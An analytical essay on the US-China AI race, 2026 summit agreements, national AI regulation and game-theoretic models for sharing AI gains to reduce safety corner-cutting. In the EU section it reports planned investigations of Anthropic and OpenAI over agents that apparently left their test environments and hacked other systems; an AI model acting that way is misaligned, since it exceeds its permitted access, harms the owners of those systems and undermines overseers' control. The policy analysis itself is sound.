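In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk expressed support. But Amodei wanted democracies to slow down only as much as they could without losing their lead over China, according to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cites Reuters. He also asked for tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a rival model's answers.

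This is the reasoning of Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which a leader can give up some of its lead to improve safety. Chip controls would lengthen the lead, so the leader could give up more of it. The weak point is that China might not slow down too, a problem Amodei called the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal.

American leaders answered by pointing to China. On 13 September, Trump said that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way, because whoever wins the AI race "wins". The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said the same day that Congress should resist an "emergency moratorium" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). He warned in a CNN interview that "China will overlap us" if the government started to regulate AI development (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*).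 The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that laboratories should be accountable for what they create but that staying ahead of China was important.

Trump's answer fits the argument well in one respect, since he plainly believes the payoff gap is large. But he also dismissed his critics as "very negative forces" who warned of things that, he said, would not happen. A president who thinks the danger is imaginary would see little point in safety rules even without competition from China.

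Johnson's position is harder to explain by competition with China alone. In Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026), he says that AI companies can regulate themselves and that "if they want to slow it down, they should." But a voluntary slowdown would reduce the United States' lead as much as one imposed by Congress, so he seems to object at least partly to government regulation itself.

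In November, Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, let outsiders test the models, and admit evaluators into their laboratories. The government could block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but would have developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

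The wait is the part that would slow progress. If each wait delayed progress by the full 90 days, two of them would use up about six months, which is more than the lowest estimate of the American lead and equal to two-thirds of the highest. The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with their older models during the wait.

*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". He meant that established companies were trying to shape the rules to suit themselves. A rich laboratory could indeed afford outside testing and resident evaluators more easily than a small one. But the 60-to-90-day wait would apply first to whichever company had the strongest model, which in December was probably Anthropic.

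Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September, when they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent systems and those with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason objects in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would cover existing systems. The bill has not become law, and Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

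### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump hosted the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Washington less than two weeks after dismissing the calls for a slowdown. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due by November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes the agreement as useful crisis management but not a major breakthrough. Experts quoted in ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) discussed a meeting that left the two countries' competition over technology unresolved.

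It helps to read both governments' accounts of the dialogue because they differ even on its name. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's statement that both countries would call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese government's text calls it AI throughout, as quoted alongside the American text in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

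Berkowitz notes that nobody has explained which incidents would qualify for the incident channel. By mid-November the governments had also not announced who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. It also reports that when Trump agreed to the channel in September, he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. That is the most direct official statement of the tradeoff between safety and competitiveness.

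After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action that uses AI. This would extend a 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi that covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. China's account, published by Xinhua as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control, but doesn't mention an agreement about military decisions.

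None of these measures limits how fast either country develops AI. In RAND's model, two countries in a prisoner's dilemma would still sign an agreement that slowed neither of them down, so the summits are not strong evidence against the argument. In a coordination game, each country needs evidence beforehand that its rival is being careful, but a government learns of a failure through an incident channel only after it has happened. Sharing test methods comes closer to providing that evidence, although a government could know its rival's methods without knowing whether the rival uses them.

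Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue for modest agreements of this kind in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026). They think that neither government will slow down, because Washington fears that China would catch up and Beijing fears falling further behind. But both countries would suffer if an AI-enabled cyberattack spread through software they share, so both have a selfish reason to help contain one. Their argument seems right, and this kind of cooperation requires very little trust.

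Competition continued during the talks. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent also argued that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). His argument resembles what Tan calls the saviour premium, where a country hurries because it trusts its own AI more than its rival's.

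News reports differ on what kind of AI regulation Trump opposed in his Shenzhen speech. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation" of AI. The Turkish agency Anadolu, in *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), reports that he opposed "globalist" regulation, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports the speech similarly. If Anadolu is right, Trump ruled out international control of AI but not necessarily American rules.

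### The European Union: later dates, new powers

The EU passed its AI Act in 2024. A few months later, Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, published a report on why Europe's economy was falling behind. Draghi counted about 100 EU laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators, and argued that they were holding back innovation. In September 2025 he called for pausing the part of the AI Act that covers high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan.

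The European Commission proposed a delay two months later, in a package called the digital omnibus. The Commission said that companies could not comply properly because the technical standards they needed were not ready, and that simpler rules would make Europe more competitive. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed on the final dates, moving the rules for most high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027 and those for AI built into products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. They also added a ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent.

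The Commission had already decided in February 2025 to withdraw a proposed law that would have made it easier for people to sue over harm from AI. Liability reduces the externality by making developers pay for the harm they cause others.

The EU's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models did not change. Developers of these models have had to assess and reduce severe risks since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce this requirement by examining models, restricting their sale and imposing fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). A company with $20 billion in turnover could be fined up to $600 million.

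The Commission may soon use these powers. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps that month, over agents that had left their test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the AI Act regulates finished products but not such tests during development.

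Fear of falling behind doesn't always lead officials to ask for weaker safety rules. Vasques and Bertuzzi report that when Christine Lagarde warned in August that Europe could miss out on AI, she backed a complete single market, better access to capital, and a company structure that works in all 27 member states. None of these remedies would make an AI model less safe. Lagarde pointed out that Europe has 6% of the world's people and 15% of its researchers, so its problem is turning research into large companies.

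### China: strict about content, looser about development

China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must go through a security assessment and register its model with the authorities. Under a 2024 technical document, the company must test the model with thousands of questions, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is not supposed to answer, many of which concern politics. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

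China softened its rules on generative AI before they took effect. A draft from April 2023 would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate, and to retrain a model within three months if it produced forbidden content. In the final version, the government asked for "effective measures" to improve data quality, dropped the three-month deadline, and exempted research and other systems that the public can't use. It also said it would encourage innovation. The government listed a general AI law in its yearly legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but left it out in 2025.

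Chinese officials talk about losing control of AI. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that the technology brought "unprecedented" risks, and called for systems to monitor them and respond to emergencies. A government-backed safety framework published that September covers loss of human control, but it isn't binding. China's binding rules on content don't require developers to check whether a model might escape control during training.

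Chinese state media treated the American slowdown debate as a dispute about how best to hold China back. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Ma Jihua, a technology analyst, as saying that American companies want "others to slow down while they keep running". Amodei's request for tighter chip controls partly supports this reading. But Ma's prediction that no company would slow down was already wrong, because OpenAI had paused some of its training in August.

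The Chinese foreign ministry replied to Amodei that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance. Xin Qiang of Fudan University told Chen that Washington's fear of being overtaken was pushing safety aside, and that governance should not become a way to lock in an existing lead. His first point is the central argument of this debate, made from the Chinese side. His second explains why a country that is behind might reject a slowdown even if it takes the danger seriously, because the leader would stay ahead if both countries stopped where they are.

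### South Korea, Japan and Britain

South Korea passed a broad AI law even though it wants to become one of the world's top three AI powers. The law took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of very large models to manage safety risks. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

Japan's AI law, passed in May 2025, imposes no fines. The government wants Japan to be the easiest country in the world to develop and use AI, and relies on guidance and existing laws. It is less worried about reckless developers than about how few Japanese people and companies use AI.

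In 2024, Britain's new Labour government promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models, but it had not published a bill by the end of 2025. In February 2025, Britain and the United States both declined to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris. Britain also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that month, though the institute continued to test models for severe risks with the developers' consent. Press reports at the time attributed the bill's delay partly to a wish not to clash with the Trump administration. If so, Britain was following an ally that is far ahead of it in AI rather than racing a rival.

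### Do countries with more at stake regulate less?

The table compares the rules that apply specifically to the most powerful models.

| Government | Position in AI development | Rules for the most powerful models | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Leader | Mostly voluntary | None specific to these models |
| California | Home of most leading developers | Published safety plans and incident reports | $1 million per violation |
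| China | Four to nine months behind | Assessment before public release, mainly of content | Suspension of the service |
| European Union | Further behind | Risk assessment, incident reports and inspection | 3% of worldwide turnover |
| South Korea | Further behind | Risk management | About $20,000 |
| Japan | Further behind | Voluntary | None |
| Britain | Further behind | Voluntary testing | None |

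Countries that expect more from AI appear to regulate it less, but the evidence is weak. The IMF expects the largest gains in the United States, followed by other advanced economies, the EU and China, and national rules become stricter in roughly the same order. Four groups are too few to establish a pattern, and Japan, South Korea and Britain, which the IMF counts together, have quite different laws. The IMF's estimates also depend partly on its view of each country's regulation. Most importantly, they don't measure the payoff gap.

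Changes within a country are more informative, because its geography, industry and wealth stay much the same. The United States led China by several months both in 2023, when Biden introduced a safety rule, and in 2025, when Trump removed it. The president changed in between. California fits the argument even less well. Its economy probably has more to gain from AI than any other state's, yet it has one of the strictest laws. However, a state does not have to worry about China's army, so California may have a smaller payoff gap than the United States.

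Countries that are behind in AI don't follow a single pattern either. Japan and Britain have few rules, while the EU has many. Some race models predict that a laggard will take more risks, but they concern a laggard that still has a chance of winning. Among those behind, only China has such a chance, and one case is too few to test the prediction.

The types of rules governments have chosen fit the argument better. If it is right, governments in a race would neglect risks they share with other countries but continue to protect their own people from everyday harm. China strictly regulates what chatbots tell Chinese users but exempts research from those rules. Trump revoked the rule on safety tests, but in May 2025 he signed a law against publishing sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

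The EU delayed rules that protect job applicants and patients at home but kept the ones on severe risks from frontier models, probably because most frontier developers are American and these rules place little burden on European companies. European governments behaved more as the argument predicts when their own companies had something to lose. In late 2023, France and Germany, each home to a promising AI developer, joined Italy in trying to replace the binding rules on these models with codes of conduct, but they succeeded only in part.

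If racing drives deregulation, governments will also tend to loosen rules when a rival gets closer. In July 2026, Kimi K3 briefly made it look as though China had caught up. Over the next few months, the US government tightened chip controls and agreed to talks on safety. Trump attacked regulation in his November speech, but in the excerpts IANS reported, he did not name any rule he planned to withdraw, possibly because there were few left.

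### Other reasons for loosening

Officials who cite China may be giving their real reason, or one that sounds better than the real one. Several other causes can explain the same decisions.

Many Republicans oppose regulation in general, and some dislike AI rules for reasons unrelated to the speed of AI development. Trump's order against state AI laws cited a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination as an example, and claimed that it might force AI models to give false answers. That law covers decisions about jobs, loans and housing, so repealing it would do almost nothing to help an American lab reach AGI first.

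Companies also lobby hard against regulation. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to protect developers from state laws and warned about competition from China in the same document. That August, AI investors and executives, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced a political fund of more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation. The heads of more than 40 companies asked the European Commission to postpone the AI Act by two years. An AI company saves money when a rule is removed, whether or not its country is in a race, so it has an incentive to use whichever argument is most likely to persuade the current government.

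Lobbying and fear of China can also work together, since a company's warning about China persuades only officials who already worry about it. This makes it difficult to say how much of the loosening each caused. When a government grants a company's request for relief, the decision does not show which argument mattered.

Some delays have more mundane causes than competition. European standards bodies were late, and a company can't easily show that it meets a standard that doesn't exist yet. The omnibus might well have passed in some form even if Europe had been ahead in AI.

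Trade policy is further evidence of what officials believe. A government that expected the winner of the AI race to gain a decisive advantage should be very reluctant to sell its rival the chips needed to win. Yet in December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200 chip in return for a quarter of the revenue. Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, and that China had ordered few because it wanted to build its own. Supporters of the sales argue that they keep China dependent on American technology, but the decision makes more sense if the administration sees AI as a very valuable industry than if it expects the first country to reach AGI to dominate the world.

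### Is the race mostly talk?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who found little sign that China was pursuing AGI, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that China's supposed race with the United States is largely rhetoric. Chinese leaders' policies were mostly about using AI throughout the economy. For example, the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for how widely people and industries should use AI. In Shenzhen, Xi Jinping also urged other Asia-Pacific economies to use AI to upgrade their industries.

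*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, warned that talk of a race could discourage cooperation and persuade governments to cut corners even if nobody was yet racing. When American politicians say that any slowdown would hand victory to China, they give China a reason to doubt that the United States would keep an agreement.

Critics can reply that Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence is mainly about the Chinese state, while companies build the models. DeepSeek's founder has said that his company's goal is AGI, and the head of Alibaba said in September 2025 that his company was working towards superintelligence. However, companies say such things to attract staff and investors, and the Chinese government could still restrain them. A stronger objection is that a government's plans can change within months and a rival might not notice until late, so an American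 official could accept everything Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote about 2025 and still worry about 2027.

A race can also start when only one country wants it. In the extension of RAND's model, one country with a large payoff gap is enough to make both cut corners. If the US government believes it is in a race and acts on that belief, China faces a faster rival and tighter chip controls, whatever it had originally planned. China's effort to build its own chips could be a sign of ambition or a response to American restrictions, and outsiders would struggle to tell which.

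American export controls suggest that the belief is sincere, because they are expensive. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion when Washington restricted sales of a weaker chip in April 2025, although the government allowed those sales again a few months later. But spending on speed and restrictions on a rival show only that the United States wants to stay ahead. They don't show that it would have kept Biden's safety rule if China had been further behind, and the Republican platform of 2024 suggests that it would not have.

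## Whether sharing the gains would reduce corner-cutting

If a large payoff gap tempts countries to cut corners on safety, they could agree in advance that whoever builds AGI first will share the gains. Such a promise makes first place worth less and second place worth more, so each country gains less from rushing.

### How large the promise must be

In the earlier example from RAND's model, first place is worth 10 points and second place 4. Cutting corners adds 0.2 to a country's chance of winning, so the temptation is 1.2, which outweighs the shared harm of 1. Abraham and colleagues did not model payments between countries, so the calculation below extends their model.

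Suppose the winner pays the loser t points. The winner keeps 10 − t and the loser gets 4 + t, so the payoff gap shrinks from 6 to 6 − 2t. The temptation becomes 0.2 × (6 − 2t), which is less than 1 if t is more than 0.5. A promise to hand over just over 5% of the prize would therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game.

A bigger payment also reduces how much the countries have to trust each other.

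| Promised payment | Payoff gap | Temptation | Confidence a country needs that its rival will take care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1.2 | Cuts corners even if certain |
| 1 | 4 | 0.8 | More than 80% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | More than 40% |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | Hardly any |

The promise to share must also bind a winner that cut corners. If cutting corners cancelled the agreement, a country could do so, win and keep all 10 points, and the temptation would still be 1.2. A tougher agreement would require a winner that cut corners to share its gains, but give nothing to a loser that cut corners. Transferring about 0.29 points would then be enough, though only if inspectors could prove who had cut corners.

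Sharing looks easier in this example than it might otherwise be, because the temptation is only slightly too large to begin with. If first place were worth 100 points and nothing else changed, the winner would have to promise the other country more than 45.5 points, close to the 48 needed for an equal split. Even if both countries promised an equal split, each would have to be about 95% sure that the other would keep its promise. A small transfer is enough when the payoff gap is modest, but when the winner would dominate, the split has to be almost equal and almost certain to happen.

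### Pledging the profits in advance

A windfall clause, first proposed in 2020, is a promise by AI companies to give away much of any extraordinary profit they make from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a clause to Armstrong and colleagues' race model. In that model, the winner's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, e, capped at complete safety.

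The winner now gives a share τ (tau) of its prize to good causes. Companies value a donated point at 1 − d, where d measures how much they would rather have kept the money. If nobody causes a disaster, the payoffs are

winner's payoff = (1 − τ) + τ(1 − d)

loser's payoff = (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d)

The donations are worth the same to a company whether it wins or loses, so the companies compete only for the part the winner keeps. The difference between winning and losing falls from e to (1 − τ)e.

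The table shows the effect for two companies that know each other's capabilities, with e = 0.5, d = 0.2 and a maximum capability, μ, of 2. The figures follow from the paper's formulas.

| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of disaster | Average payoff per company |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 0.58 |
| 25% | 18% | 0.62 |
| 50% | 13% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 3% | 0.77 |
| All of it | 0% | 0.80 |

The companies do better by giving everything away, because they lose a fifth of the prize's value but no longer risk a disaster that would leave them with nothing. Bova and colleagues found that companies would accept a full pledge if d was at most about 0.4.

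A company that already knows it is ahead may want to sign too. A company with a lead of 0.2 would normally choose a safety level of 0.4. If both companies pledged about 65% of the prize, the leader could be completely safe, and its expected payoff would rise from 0.4 to 0.87. But a leader far enough ahead to be completely safe anyway would only lose money by signing.

The fall to zero risk is unrealistic. Companies in this model neglect safety only to win, whereas real companies may also do it to save money or because they underestimate the danger. The model also assumes that the winner pays, although Bova and colleagues acknowledge that such a wealthy company could disrupt legal proceedings against it. Finally, the model covers companies, and two rival governments might disagree about which causes are good, which would make the donations worth less to at least one of them.

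### Paying the laggard with knowledge

Stafford and Trager's *IAEA Solution* does not rely on the winner's promise, because the leader compensates its rivals during the race. The name refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear energy and checks that they are not building weapons with it.

In the model, two states accumulate AI knowledge one discovery at a time. Their research can cause accidents that hurt both. At some unknown point, a discovery leads to transformative AI, which benefits the state that finds it and harms the other from then on.

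Under the pact, the laggard stops its own research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state cheats, both go back to racing. While the pact holds, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gets tested technology for free. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

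The pact holds without outside enforcement only if both states would lose by breaking it. In one example, a state that does research has a 40% chance of a discovery each round, and each discovery has a 10% chance of leading to transformative AI.

- With a gap of one discovery, the laggard breaks the pact because it has a good chance of overtaking the leader.
- With a gap of two, both keep it.
- With a gap of three or more, the leader breaks it because it has little to fear from a race.

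Other settings allow a wider range of gaps. If ordinary AI advances bring only small benefits, a laggard far enough behind drops out even without a pact.

Higher stakes can make this pact easier to keep, the opposite of the result in RAND's model. In the example, losing subtracts 4 points a round. If it subtracted only 1, the laggard would accept the pact at any gap, but the leader would always break it. The leader shares only because it fears a race, and lower stakes weaken that fear.

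Cash can fail where knowledge works. If the leader pays the laggard in money, the gap between them grows until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and plans to resume racing before it falls that far behind. The leader foresees that too and stops paying earlier still, and the deal unravels from the end back to the start. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough for the leader to go on sharing. (Stafford and Trager also found cases where only cash works.)

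One real-world example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union left this exchange out of their original draft, but added it because other countries, including some that could have built a bomb within a decade, objected to getting nothing in return. About 40 countries are able to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

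The treaty's record is mixed, though. Stafford and Trager cite studies finding that countries given civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons. One of those studies also found that joining the treaty made a country less likely to start a weapons programme. American protection gave some countries another reason not to build nuclear weapons.

China is a poor fit for the laggard's role in the model. It would have to stop its own frontier research and rely on American discoveries, but the leader never shares the final discovery, so the payoff gap between winning and losing stays as large as before. A middle-sized country with little hope of winning would give up much less by taking that role.

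### Where a deal could break down

The winner of a real race might refuse to share the gains. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, point out that only a handful of rich countries have met the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. A country that had just become much stronger than everyone else would be even harder to hold to a promise to share.

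The best way to make a promise to share the gains credible is to distribute ownership before anyone wins. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes that investors around the world should be able to own part of the companies that develop AGI. If a Chinese fund owned a tenth of the winning American company, it would be entitled to a tenth of any profits the company paid out. The US government could still freeze the shares, as Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022. It might hold back to avoid scaring off other investors, but it would have less reason to do so if the country no longer needed foreign money.

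Sharing can also strengthen a rival. Dennis and colleagues warn that giving AI technology to a laggard could narrow the capability gap and draw it into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. The leader can reduce this danger by offering access to finished models on its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. But a laggard will hesitate to give up its own research in exchange for access the leader can withdraw. Cash is harder to take back, but the laggard could spend it on chips for its own AI development.

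Safety research may be the easiest thing to share. Rendall and colleagues argue that every country has a reason to spread solutions to AI alignment, since a rival's uncontrolled AI would endanger everyone. Sharing these solutions reduces what a country must give up to be safe, without requiring the winner to pay anyone later. However, some alignment methods would also make a rival's AI more useful. Training models on human feedback, for example, helped turn language models into popular chatbots.

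Concern for relative gains creates a different obstacle because it can lead a country to refuse a deal that would make both countries better off. Suppose a leader has a 75% chance of winning, and a deal requires the winner to pay the loser 1 point. The leader expects to pay 0.5 points more than it receives, but the deal spares each country a harm of 1 point, so it should sign. If its rivalry coefficient is 0.5, however, each point the rival gains counts as a loss of half a point. The expected payment then counts as a loss of 0.75 and avoiding the harm is worth only 0.5, so the leader refuses.

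Equals don't have this problem, since neither expects to pay more than it receives. This favours signing a deal before anyone has a clear lead, which is no longer possible for the United States and China. Even between equals, rivalry would increase the payment needed. In RAND's example, a rivalry coefficient of 0.5 raises it from 0.5 points to about 2.2 points.

Even with a generous deal, neither country could be sure that the other wasn't cutting corners on safety, so they would still need ways to check on each other. Rendall and colleagues question whether states would accept the monitoring this requires.

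Sharing does make imperfect verification more useful. Inspectors who could make a government only 60% confident in its rival would be good enough if the promised payment were 2 points, but not if it were 1. Stafford and Trager also found that their pact can sometimes survive when the leader cannot tell whether the laggard is doing secret research, particularly if transformative AI is far off or accidents would be very harmful.

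Sharing computing power could provide some of the verification. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could check what kind of work their customers were doing, to make sure nobody used shared chips to train a dangerous model. A country could still train one on its own chips.

### What governments share now

Most existing plans would share AI with poorer countries. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes shared technology as a way to persuade countries behind the frontier to join. In one proposal, an international body would certify countries that met safety standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

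The sums so far are small. Dennis and colleagues mention an American partnership that pledged $100 million for AI in developing countries, about 0.04% of annual corporate investment in AI worldwide. In its Global AI Governance Initiative, China promises "shared benefits" and help with infrastructure. In July 2025, China also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. That same month, Trump ordered a programme to export American chips, models and software as a package.

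Such programmes may do a lot of good, but they don't make second place more attractive to the United States or China. They could even widen the payoff gap if they help the leader win customers who would otherwise have gone to the laggard. The talks between Trump and Xi in 2026 dealt with risks and incidents, and the two governments announced no plan to divide the gains.

Chinese companies probably do most of the sharing between the United States and China, by publishing model weights that American firms can use for free. An American firm therefore loses less by falling behind, but the Chinese companies have made no binding promise to publish their next models.

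### Widening the gap on purpose

American export controls are meant to keep China behind. Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not import the best chips could often rent them in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. According to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a new rule gives foreign data centres 90 days to get an American licence if they supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the chips are going to a data centre owned by an American company.

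Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule took effect on 19 November and covers any customer with a Chinese parent company. For certain data centres, EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) gives a threshold of 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. It also reports that China threatened to retaliate.

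In its announcement, the Commerce Department's export control bureau gave national security as the reason for the rule and did not mention using the lead to make AI safer (BIS, 2026).

Controls make China less likely to win, but they can also make losing worse. If they reduced the value of second place from 4 points to 3 in RAND's example, the winner would have to promise more than 1 point, instead of 0.5, to end the dilemma.

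Patchy enforcement makes it hard to tell how much the controls have slowed China. In early 2025, the Commerce Department said it would not enforce a Biden-era rule and would replace it, but it did nothing until November 2026. Meanwhile, AsiaOne reports, billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used. China's fairly steady lag is therefore a poor guide to what tight controls would achieve.

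### Does a secure lead buy time for safety?

Supporters of export controls argue that a country with a wide lead can take the time to be careful. Armstrong and colleagues' model and the formulas in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* both support this argument. The table uses that paper's model and assumes that the winner takes everything, a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, and uncertainty (σ) is 0.2. The last column shows the share of the winner's prize that the laggard would have to receive to agree to pause alongside the leader.

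| Capability gap | What the countries do | Chance of catastrophe | Share the laggard needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both pause or both race | 0% or 15% | None |
| 0.2 | Leader pauses, laggard races | 7% | 22% |
| 0.6 | Leader pauses, laggard races | 1.4% | 40% |

Tripling the lead from 0.2 to 0.6 cuts the danger by more than three-quarters, because the laggard rarely wins. It also makes it harder to persuade the laggard not to race by offering it a share of the gains, since a country that is far behind gives up little safety by racing. The drop in danger depends on the assumption that the laggard's AI is dangerous only if it wins. If a cruder system can also cause a disaster, as Stafford, Trager and Dafoe assume in their model of laggards, a wide lead could provoke the laggard into a dangerous gamble even though it is unlikely to win.

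Trying to build such a lead is also risky because it could provoke the spying or attacks that Katzke and Futerman expect from a frightened rival.

Past cases give little reason to expect a leader to use its lead for safety. The United States kept building missiles for years after it learned it was ahead of the Soviet Union, and it scrapped Biden's rule on safety tests while it led China. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are a better example of a leader taking time for safety, but nothing the company published suggests that it paused because of the lead over China.

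It is also difficult for any one American company to use the country's lead over China to slow down, because its closest rivals are American too. The lead gives American companies more time only if they slow down together, which would probably require a law like the one Amodei proposed or an agreement that the government allowed.

A leader could try to secure its lead while offering the laggard a guarantee. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a dominant United States might share some benefits with rival states to reassure them that it would respect their basic economic and security interests. China would have good reason to doubt such an offer from a government that was also tightening chip controls. Washington could make the offer more believable by starting with something small that China could use immediately, such as guaranteed access to medical AI, and by continuing to provide it when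 relations were bad.
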